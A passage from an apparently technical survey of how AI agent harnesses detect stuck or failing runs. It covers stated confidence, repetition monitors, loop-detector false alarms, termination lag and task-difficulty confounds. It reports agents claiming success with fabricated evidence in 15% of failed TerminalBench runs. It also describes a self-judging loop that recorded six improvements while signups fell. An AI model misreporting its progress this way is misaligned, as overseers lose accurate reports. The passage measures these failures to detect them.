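The early results were better for agents that work through a command line. The researchers tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in realistic command-line environments. The table compares the AUROC of stated confidence on TerminalBench 2.0 with the same models' average on the three research benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
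| GLM-4.7 | Coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

*Last Step Matters* attributes the difference to whether an agent's actions have lasting effects. A research agent can abandon a poor search easily because searching changes nothing. A coding agent creates and modifies files, which constrain what it can do later, so its confidence halfway through a run reflects a situation that will still matter at the end. In support of this, agents switched paths in 50.0% of TerminalBench runs, with an average of 2.1 switches, and in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5.

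But switching was even less common on Humanity's Last Exam, at 36.9% of runs and 1.3 switches, and early confidence was a weak signal there too. Runs on that benchmark were shorter, which left less time for switches, so the counts are not fully comparable. Still, the frequency of switching can't be the whole explanation.

Tool feedback may also affect how well confidence separates failing from successful runs. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident, while code interpreters made them less so. It suggests this is because search results are noisy, whereas running code gives a definite result. Failed tests could lower confidence in failing runs but not in successful ones, which would raise AUROC whether or not the agent switched paths.

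The signals were much weaker in other coding experiments. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. At three points in each run, a second agent using the same model read the work so far and estimated the chance of success.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% of the run | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
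|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

The average estimates fell for all three models, by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. Only Claude's fall had a statistically significant relation to the outcome, and its estimates unexpectedly fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). An alarm triggered by the steepest falls would have flagged successful runs slightly more often. This is evidence against treating a decline in confidence as a sign of failure without testing it first.

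Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. The second agent's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 when it reviewed the final code change, slightly lower than the 0.53 to 0.64 it reached after reading only the task and the existing code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. With 100 tasks, the differences are too uncertain to establish this, but they don't support the strong final signal found in deep research.

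Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. The TerminalBench agents rated their own next steps, while the reviewers on SWE-Bench Pro rated another agent's work and could not run tests. The models and tasks also differed. A harness developer therefore can't assume an AUROC of 0.7 just because the agent writes code.

When an agent estimates its own chances of success as it works, a fast early rise can be a better sign than a slow one, but the difference can fade as the run continues. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents for this estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster in runs that would succeed than in runs that would fail, so AUROC improved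 at first. It then fell below its starting value as confidence in the failing runs caught up.

Most of the OpenAI models in the same experiment became better at distinguishing success from failure as they progressed, but GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning effort did not. The models that reasoned at length before acting were no better than the others at judging their chances of success.

Newer models may be unreliable at a different point in the run than older ones. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked agents on simulated customer-service tasks to report which stage of the task they had reached. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 were right in at least 87% of reports before acting and after finishing, but in no more than 12% during the work. GPT-6 Astra was right in every report during the work, once the researchers ignored a formatting error, but in only 48% after finishing. This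 change between model versions is a reason to retest a detector whenever the model changes, although the study measured stage reports rather than confidence scores.

### Stepwise checks on shorter tasks

Confidence in individual steps can be a very good indicator of errors when a wrong step cannot be undone. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared two ways of finding errors in responses from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. One scored the whole response at once, and the other scored each step separately and flagged the response if any step scored low.

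The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school math problems that take about 5 steps each, and CoQA, a set of conversations with about 13.5 questions each. The table gives the AUROC for two of the scoring methods.

| Scoring method | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, stepwise | CoQA, whole | CoQA, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| A model trained to score answers | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

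A separate scoring model trained on labelled examples gave the best results. The agent's own stated confidence was close to guessing on GSM8K and only slightly better on CoQA. Scoring each step was not always better than scoring the whole solution. Mavi and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge without training it for the task, and it reached 0.88 on whole GSM8K solutions but only 0.67 when it scored the steps.

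CoQA suits the stepwise method because a conversation counts as failed if any answer is wrong, so the lowest confidence score is the right one to check. The Llama model answered 81% of the questions correctly, but only 16% of its conversations had no errors. In deep research, an agent can make a bad search, abandon it and still find the answer, so a low score at one step matters much less. This may be why taking the lowest confidence so far added only 0.02 to the AUROC in *Last Step Matters*.

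A stepwise check on CoQA uses the scores to find errors in answers the model has already given, while an early alarm has to use them to predict what an agent will do next.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

A model can learn to state better early predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks with a reward for accurate confidence. If *c* is the confidence at a step, between 0 and 1, and *Y* is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the basic reward is

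1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

When a run fails, the reward is 0.19 for a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.96 for a confidence of 0.2. Over many runs, the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of success. Four versions of this training raised the AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 without reducing the success rate.

Most of the gain, however, came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same limit without using stated confidence. Across 147,002 coding runs, the early steps distinguished failing from successful attempts at the same task no better than chance.

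Hathidara also compared the trained model's confidence with a simpler predictor that used only step number and output length. On recorded runs from three environments, the simpler predictor had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. Confidence had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, so it did better only in the third environment. Step number and output length take almost no computation to measure, and a confidence detector that needs extra queries is worth using only if it outperforms them.

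### A failed run need not be stuck

All these experiments test whether confidence predicts failure, but many failed runs never get stuck. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on TerminalBench tasks. For each run, human annotators identified the error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered, and what it mainly did from then on.

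| Main behaviour after that point | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% |

Only 15% of the failed runs mainly repeated one approach. Some of the runs that repaired the wrong problem would also count as stuck, since the invoice agent gets stuck that way. Even if all of them counted, the two groups would make up only 39% of the failures. They would account for 68% of the wasted steps, though, so detecting them could still save a lot of computation.

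A detector could therefore find every stuck run and still score poorly at predicting failure. *Last Step Matters* does not label stuck runs, so its AUROC of 0.60 at the halfway point does not measure how well confidence detects them.

Zhao and colleagues offer another reason early confidence may be uninformative. In failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of it came at around step 16. In between, an agent may have had no evidence that should lower its confidence. In one run, a command to enter a folder failed without printing an error. The agent then built a website in the wrong place and saw no sign of trouble until step 23.

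*Last Step Matters* found repetition to be a better early predictor of failure than confidence in its one direct comparison of the two. A newer model, GLM-5.1, monitored GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp. At each point, GLM-5.1 read the run so far and judged the risk of failure from patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches.

| Progress | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of the repetition monitor |
|---|---|---|
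| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The monitor did better at every point before the end, though part of its advantage may come from using a newer model as an outside observer. The comparison covers only one agent model and one benchmark. Halfway through the runs, the monitor ranked a successful run as riskier than a failed one in about a third of pairs, which is too often to justify stopping runs based on the monitor alone.

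## Productive work that repeats and stuck work that varies

The repetition monitor in *Last Step Matters* probably makes errors partly because a lot of useful work is repetitive. *DeLoop* reports that Qwen3-8B repeated an earlier call in 35.5% of its 13,504 steps on CodeGym, a set of coding puzzles that agents solve through tool calls. About 30% of those repeats returned a new result, and an alarm on every repeated call would have flagged them too.

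The other 70% don't always indicate a stuck run either. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task in 52% of the runs that contained at least one repeat with the same result, compared with 88% of its other runs. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Useful work that looks like a loop

The table lists common kinds of productive repetition and what each looks like when it goes wrong.

| Work | What repeats | What should change | Stuck version |
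|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning tests after edits | The test command, which keeps results comparable | The failures | Every edit leaves the same failures |
| Paging through a long file | The tool and file name | The lines returned | The agent rereads lines it still has |
| Polling a slow job | The whole call and often the result | Eventually, the job's status | The job has crashed or already ended |
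| Refining a search | Most words of the query | The pages found | New wording finds the same pages |
| Trying parameters in turn | Everything except one value | The measured result | The value has no effect, or the agent tries it again |
| Making one edit in many files | The edit | The file | The agent redoes finished files |
| Checking finished work | Tests and file reads | Possibly nothing | No further check could change the decision to stop |

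Whether test reruns cause a false alarm depends on how the rule counts repeats. According to a comment in the source file *loop guard.rs*, its rule, which requires five identical calls in a row, never fires on a normal cycle of reading, editing and testing. But it would also miss the stuck invoice run, as would any rule that requires consecutive repeats.

When an agent pages through a file, a harness can count the new lines each call returns. Reading a 2,000-line file 200 lines at a time takes 10 calls, and each should return 200 lines that the agent has not read before. A counter of consecutive reads, which *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* found too coarse, doesn't measure whether the lines are new.

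Summarizing an agent's history complicates counting repeats, because earlier results may no longer be in the model's prompt. In a *DeLoop* experiment, Qwen3-8B repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the prompt contained the record of that call, and in 48.8% when the researchers removed the record. After a summary, an agent may need to reread a file to recover its contents, even though the result exactly matches an earlier one.

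Polling is harder to judge, because a necessary wait and a pointless one can produce identical logs. An agent that checks a 20-minute build once a minute might get "running" 19 times. In a post titled *Bug* on Google's AI developer forum, a user describes a status command that kept returning "RUNNING" for commands that had already finished. The agent would poll for five to ten minutes or more, several times per session, until the user cancelled. To tell these cases apart, the harness needs evidence beyond the calls and their results, such as the operating system's list of running processes.

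The agent platform OpenClaw's documentation page *Tool-loop detection* describes a separate detector for known polling calls. The platform's general rule warns after 10 identical calls, which would be halfway through the build. It blocks after 20 only if the results are also identical. When it compares shell command results, it ignores details such as duration and process ID. These rules are off by default, and the documentation recommends them mainly for smaller models.

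A productive search can look more repetitive than a stuck one. Suppose an agent searches for "bridge collapse 1907", then "Quebec bridge collapse 1907", then "Quebec bridge collapse 1907 inquiry report". The first two queries have a Jaccard overlap of 0.75, and the last two have 0.67. Two of the useless invoice searches described earlier had an overlap of only 0.40. The number of new pages in the results would distinguish productive searches from stuck ones better than the wording of the queries.

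An agent that tries cache sizes of 64, 128 and 256 megabytes issues commands that differ only in a number. Embeddings capture such differences poorly, which also caused the false alarms on share prices. A bad result still rules out a value, so the agent can be learning even while its best score stays flat.

*fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* (SandyTao520, 2026) describes false alarms in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. A language model that checked recent turns for loops had flagged legitimate batch edits, such as adding headers to many files. The model did not receive the user's request, and its instructions did not tell it to compare the tool calls' arguments, so calls to the same tool on different files looked like repetition.

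The revised detector receives the user's request and must compare file paths, line numbers and content. Its instructions also exempt repeated builds and debugging that makes progress. The first check now comes at turn 40 instead of 30, and the default interval between checks is 10 turns instead of 3. An automated reviewer warned that text in the request might manipulate the detector, so the developers put the request inside tags. The project merged the change in March 2026 with software tests but no measured false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much the change helped.

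Users of the code editor Cursor have reported similar problems. In *Too aggressive loop detection*, a developer of agent tools could not test them because each test requires several calls and the detector interrupted it. In *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)*, an agent kept stopping even though it called different tools, apparently because its reasoning before each call was similar. The release notes for Roo Code, a coding agent, list a fix for false "stuck in a loop" errors. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often.

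### A debugging run under three rules

In an invented run, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates. It issues the same test command five times and makes a different edit before each of the last four. The number of failing tests goes 12, 9, 5, 5, 5. Suppose the harness applies three rules:

- **Action-only.** The rule fires on the third identical call, even if there are other calls in between.
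- **Action-and-result.** The rule fires on the third identical call with an identical result.
- **No-progress.** The rule fires when two tests in a row bring no new low in the number of failures. If *b*ₜ is the lowest number up to test *t*, the condition is *b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₂.

| Test | Failures | Identical calls | Identical calls and results | Tests since the last new low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
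| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | **3 (fires)** | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | **3 (fires)** | **2 (fires)** |

The action-only rule fires just after the largest improvement in the run. The other two rules fire at the fifth test, after two edits without an improvement.

They agree only because this example assumes that the last three outputs are identical. If the output includes how long the tests took, no two results match and the action-and-result rule never fires. It also doesn't fire if each edit fixes one test and breaks another, so that five tests fail each time but not the same five. The no-progress rule fires in both cases because it compares only the number of failures. It also works if the agent changes the test command, provided the counts still cover the same tests.

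The number alone isn't enough to tell whether the run is stuck at the fifth test. If the same five errors come back each time, the edits are probably missing the cause. But if an error has changed from "month not found" to "day out of range", the program now gets further before it fails, and the agent may be close to a fix.

### What counts as progress

Four kinds of evidence can excuse repetition, and each can mislead.

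| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new result | A search finds pages the agent has not read | The difference may be a timestamp, or new information that does not help |
| A changed state | A file differs from its earlier version | The stuck invoice agent changes the file with every edit |
| A better score | Fewer tests fail | The agent may have deleted a test, and fixing an import error can raise the number of failures by letting more tests run |
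| A subgoal met | The agent reproduces the bug | Many tasks have no clear subgoals, and the agent may decide for itself that it has met one |

*DeLoop* provides some evidence that a repeated call can return a new result without being useful. Its training method reduced repeated calls that returned the same result from 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps to 2.5%, and those that returned a new result from 10.6% to 5.8%. The agent also took about a third as many steps per task, but its success rate stayed at about 25%, so many of the calls that had returned something new were apparently not needed.

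A score has the opposite weakness and can stay flat while the agent learns a lot. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) studied five models on software tasks. They saved the agent's patch, meaning its changes to the code, after every step and later ran the benchmark's tests on each version. In runs that reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code came at a median of step 9 to step 45, depending on the model and benchmark. That edit was already correct in 38% to 82% of those runs.

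For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, the median first edit came at step 30, and 82% of first edits were correct, so in a typical run the test score would stay flat for about 30 steps and then jump straight to a full solution. An alarm after 20 steps without an edit would have interrupted at least half of the runs that went on to find a correct patch. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a harness that responds to repeated reading without an edit, and notes that such responses can break loops but can also interrupt useful repetition.

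A harness can avoid interrupting an investigation by counting finished pieces of work instead of steps. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a harness for agents that do AI research. After every five commits (saved changes to the code), it prompts the agent to reassess whether progress has plateaued and to try a larger structural change if small refinements have stalled. Reading does not advance the counter, so a long investigation cannot trigger the check, but neither can a stuck agent that never commits anything. The check also relies on the agent to judge its own progress.

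### Varied work without progress

Similarity rules can also miss a stuck agent when its actions vary. Suppose a user asks an agent to speed up a web page that takes 4.1 seconds to load. The agent reads the server settings, profiles the database, searches the documentation, compresses the images and rewrites the cache. The page still takes 4.1 seconds to load, but a repetition detector would not flag the run because the agent used different tools on different files.

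Repairing the wrong problem may waste more computation than repeating the same approach. It wasted more steps in the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined. An agent that switches paths isn't necessarily making progress, since the new path may rest on the same mistaken diagnosis as the old one.

A no-progress rule would catch the slow-page run if the harness measured the loading time itself. But it would also flag a competent agent that needs five experiments to rule out five causes. To separate these cases, a harness could have the agent record what each experiment ruled out, then check whether later steps use that record. A weakness of this approach is that it relies on the agent's own account of what it has learned.

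### Loops that judge their own progress

Park and Choi tested a loop that relied on the agent's own reports of its progress. The agent's task was to edit a signup website so that more users signed up, and it claimed an improvement in every cycle.

A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The result depended on whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps signup took and how long the text was. The agent could not reach the simulator through the network or its files. The agent, tools and task stayed the same while Park and Choi changed how the harness decided which edits to keep:

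- **Self-report.** The harness kept a change if the agent had edited the files and explained why the change should help. In practice, it kept everything.
- **A separate judge.** A stronger model read the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demanded evidence and told it to reject by default.
- **Measured result.** The harness kept a change only if simulated signups rose.

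Each condition had three runs of six cycles. The site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Who or what decides | Changes kept (of 18) | Share of kept changes with no gain | Highest signups (average) | Final signups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's self-report | 18 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A separate judge | 9 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured result | 8 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

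The harness kept only changes that raised signups, so the 0% follows from that rule. The findings are in the other two rows. In one self-report run, signups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles as the agent shortened the signup process and rewrote the landing page. Signups then fell to 91 as it added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, but the loop's own record listed six improvements in a row.

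The judge kept 4 of the 10 changes that brought no gain and rejected 3 of the 8 that helped. This sample is too small to show that it did better than chance. It did much better when Park and Choi gave the agent a task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. On that task, it kept only changes that met another requirement, whereas half of the changes kept on self-report were useless. This suggests that a judge can detect stagnation if the material it reads contains the evidence, such as a failed test in the agent's history.

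The main objection is that Park and Choi chose how much each feature of the page affected signups, and the judge had no way to know what they chose. They reply that most plausible ideas also fail in experiments on real websites. That makes the direction of the result believable, but the 44% still depends on their simulator's settings.

The measured result was also an imperfect standard. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated signups rose, so the change counted as a gain. The judge rejected the change because it would add unverified signups, and that would be a good reason on a real site.

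A rule that keeps only measured gains can also block valid work with no immediate benefit, such as tidying the code or accepting a temporary decline on the way to a better design. Park and Choi suggest applying strict rules only after progress has stalled for some time. The agent did not seem to need the measurements. When it was told only whether the harness had kept each change, final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also saw the measurements.

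Park and Choi began this work after observing a consumer web service that an agent loop had operated for about six weeks. The loop accepted a cycle if it produced a new way of analysing the business. It evaluated 57 of its 61 cycles and accepted all 57. Meanwhile, visitor numbers, signups, payments and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The loop identified the stagnation, but that finding could itself count as a new analysis. A rule against repeated text would probably have flagged little, because each cycle had to produce something new.

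After an outside check began to require real-world results, the next few cycles turned from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single anonymised case without a control group, and Park and Choi report a change in the loop's behaviour, not an increase in users.

### Work that continues after the solution

Some runs stop making progress because the agent has already solved the task. Cim and colleagues call the number of remaining steps *termination lag*. If the first correct patch appears at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, then

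termination lag = *S* − *F*

A run that reaches a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run. The table gives medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

| Model | Benchmark | Termination lag (steps) | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 18 | 37% |
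| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verified | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 6 | 36% |

In the settings that Cim and colleagues analysed in detail, agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on verification, such as running tests or building the project. They spent another 15% to 29% on exploration, such as reading files and reviewing their changes. Further edits to the source code made up only 2% to 6% of the steps, except for Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, where the figure was 19%.

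Productive work that repeats can look a lot like a stuck run in a log. The agent reruns the same tests, gets the same results and rereads files, while its score stays flat. All three rules from the debugging example could fire. The clearest difference is that the tests keep passing, whereas in a stuck run they keep failing.

But passing tests do not prove that the agent has finished, because its own tests can pass on a wrong patch and it could not run the benchmark's hidden tests. Some checking was necessary, since the first edit was wrong in 18% to 62% of the runs that eventually reached a correct patch. The lag therefore measures how much work a perfect stopping rule could save, which is more than a real harness would be likely to save.

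Continuing also has risks. In 1% to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. To prevent this kind of loss, the harness in *Beyond Final Scores* instructs the agent to save each verified improvement and restore the best version before finishing. For a coding agent, this safeguard works only if the available tests can detect the damage.

An agent can also fall into a true loop after it has finished. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data, the model often failed to recognise that a task was complete and repeated a tool call instead. A prompt from the harness to write a summary ended 12 of 14 such loops. Here an alarm correctly flags wasted steps, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a prediction of failure, and restarting the run could discard a correct solution.

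## Telling a hard task from a failing run

Most of the AUROCs in earlier sections were computed on runs pooled across many tasks, so they could partly reflect a detector's ability to recognise hard tasks. Knowing which tasks are hard helps a harness choose what to work on, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to interrupt a run, since some runs of a hard task succeed and some runs of an easy one fail. Testing a detector for that decision requires comparing failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model.

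### A predictor that ignores the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent ran ten times on each task, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor uses only each task's failure rate as the risk score. Every run of the first task then gets 0.1, and every run of the second gets 0.9.

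The 20 runs include 10 failures and 10 successes, which make 100 pairs of one failed and one successful run. A pair counts as one point if the failed run has the higher score and half a point if the scores are tied.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Scores | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 81 |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 4.5 |
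| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 4.5 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90 / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in the middle two rows, which are all ties, so it is 9 / 18 = 0.50, the same as guessing.

In general, let *h*(*f*, *s*) be the points for a failed run *f* and a successful run *s*. If *F* and *S* are the numbers of failed and successful runs, then

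pooled AUROC = Σ *h*(*f*, *s*) / (*F* × *S*), summed over all pairs

within-task AUROC = Σ *h*(*f*, *s*) / Σᵤ (*F*ᵤ × *S*ᵤ), summed over pairs with the same task and model

Here *F*ᵤ and *S*ᵤ count the failed and successful runs for one combination *u* of task and model. If *w* is the share of all pairs that come from the same combination, the two measures are related by

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × AUROC of the remaining pairs

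In the Django example, *w* is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because each new task adds many more pairs with other tasks than within itself. In the main collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks or different models. With *w* that small, improving a detector from guessing to perfect within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003.

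Many benchmarks record only one run per task. For these benchmarks, *w* is exactly zero, as Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, and no pooled score can show whether a detector recognises a failing run.

### How far difficulty explains high scores

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used public collections in which the same model attempted each task several times. They scored each of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama-3 models using the failure rate of the same model's other runs on that task, which gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Recent failure predictors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so the task's history could account for results that high.

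When a task has no earlier attempts, its description may be enough to predict the outcome of a run. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten subject areas, the benchmark's difficulty and subject labels predicted outcomes with a pooled AUROC of 0.83. Classifiers that used the early part of each run reached only 0.73 to 0.75 pooled, and 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks. EarlyEval, a published predictor, scored up to 0.72 on another collection when predicting before the agent's first step.

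The relationship between run length and failure depends on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that each agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones. But agents take more steps on hard tasks whether or not they succeed. Among different agents attempting the same task, the successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. Stronger agents may work for longer, which would confound this comparison. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the task and the model fixed, three simple measures of a run's length so far had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

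Repetition could behave in the same way, since the transcript scan in the government exercise flagged it much more often on hard tasks.

The same issue occurs in models that reason without tools. Some researchers have reported that whether a maths solution will be correct can be predicted from the model's hidden states after only a few tokens. Bulut reconstructed one such result and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but when comparing attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. The pooled score was apparently high because the hidden states differed between problems, and some problems were harder than others.

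### When a run starts to reveal its outcome

In some collections, information about the individual run appears only after some time. The table shows Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' results for the Llama-3 runs. Their classifier used message lengths, errors, repetition, the variety of tools and the wording of the first few turns.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
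| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The later rows leave out runs that had already ended, which might have made the remaining ones easier to classify. To check this, the researchers followed a fixed group of 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

A second collection, of 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, showed no such rise. Within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty, while pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Using the same eight features on both collections did not remove the difference between them.

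Model strength may explain it. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, failures were harder to predict for more capable models (correlation −0.66). Within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. After ten turns, it was also higher for the smallest Llama-3 model (0.64) than for the largest (0.57). These models differ in more than capability, but the pattern fits the earlier finding in *TIDE* that the largest models hardly looped. A detector tested on a weak model may therefore do much worse on a strong one.

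Srinivasan and colleagues looked harder for an early signal. Their 147,002 runs cover four combinations of model and harness. One of the four is the Qwen3-Coder collection, so the two studies are not independent on that part. They measured progress in tokens and focused on the 20,000-token mark, when nearly all runs are still going.

Their main classifier combined features of the task description with up to 18 counts from the run so far, including repeated shell commands, error outputs, files inspected, edits and tests. Its within-task AUROC at 20,000 tokens was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. They then tried two methods that task difficulty could not distract:

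- They trained a classifier only on the differences between failed and successful runs of the same task. Its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51 across the settings.
- They fine-tuned a small language model to read the task and the most recent messages, again using pairs of runs from the same task. Across 32,406 runs of the Qwen3-Coder agent, its AUROC was 0.50.

There were enough data for this result to count as evidence against an effect. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, the 90% confidence interval for the first method was 0.49 to 0.51. The result was the same for tasks the agent usually solved and tasks it usually failed, so early mistakes were no easier to detect on easy tasks.

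A weak signal emerged later in the Qwen3-Coder runs:

| Tokens so far | Within-task AUROC | Runs still active |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 0.50 | nearly all |
| 30,000 | 0.52 | 93% |
| 40,000 | 0.54 | 69% |
| 60,000 | 0.56 | 23% |

Even when measured after the run ended, the share of the reference solution that the agent's edits overlapped scored only 0.62. This measure is limited because some correct solutions differ from the reference, but the low score also shows how similar failed and successful runs of the same task can be.

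### Loops that begin later

We can learn little from these results about an agent that gets stuck halfway through a long run. At 20,000 tokens, 88% of the active Qwen3-Coder runs had executed a test, but only 33% had made a detectable edit. Most of the runs without one could not yet have begun a loop of editing and retesting like the invoice agent's.

The features were also cruder than those a good loop detector would use. A count of repeated commands doesn't show whether the results change. No one labelled which runs were stuck, so the classifiers learned to predict failure in general.

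AUROC can also make a rare but reliable alarm look useless. Suppose an alarm fires on 5% of failed runs and never on a successful run of the same task. If we pair each failed run with each successful one, the failed run scores higher in 5% of pairs and ties in the other 95%. The AUROC is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, although every alarm is correct. A loop detector could therefore be useful even if its within-task AUROC late in a run is only slightly above 0.50, and measuring its precision and recall on labelled loops would show this.

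Such an alarm is more tightly limited at 20,000 tokens. The interval around 0.50 is so narrow that, if a classifier had made full use of the alarm, it could have fired on only about 2% of failed runs.

### Checkpoints that depend on how the run ends

Many studies measure prediction at a checkpoint set as a fraction of the finished run, such as 25% or 50%. A live monitor cannot locate that checkpoint because the run's final length is not yet known. Choosing checkpoints this way can also raise the detector's score, even if the detector receives only the steps up to that point.

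Suppose every run of a task starts at 90% confidence and loses one point per step, whether or not it will succeed. Successful runs last 20 steps and failed runs last 40. At step 10, every run is at 80%, so confidence can't distinguish the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. If a researcher instead compares the runs at their halfway points, the successful runs are at step 10 with 80% confidence and the failed runs are at step 20 with 70%. Confidence now separates the two groups perfectly, but only because the researcher used the runs' final lengths to choose which steps to compare.

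Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this effect with their reconstruction of Automata, a published predictor that represents a run as a series of moves between types of activity. Its AUROC was 0.63 at 25% of the finished run's length, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of the run visible. Final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, so it probably accounts for much of the advantage at the 25% point.

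Comparing runs of the same task does not remove this problem if the comparison mixes early and late steps. In Hathidara's experiments on simulated household tasks, before any training, step number alone reached a within-task AUROC of 0.75 over all steps, while the agent's stated confidence reached 0.65. Hathidara therefore also compared confidence only between runs of the same task at the same step, which gave an AUROC of 0.63. This comparison is closest to what a live harness could use.

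### Stopping runs to save tokens

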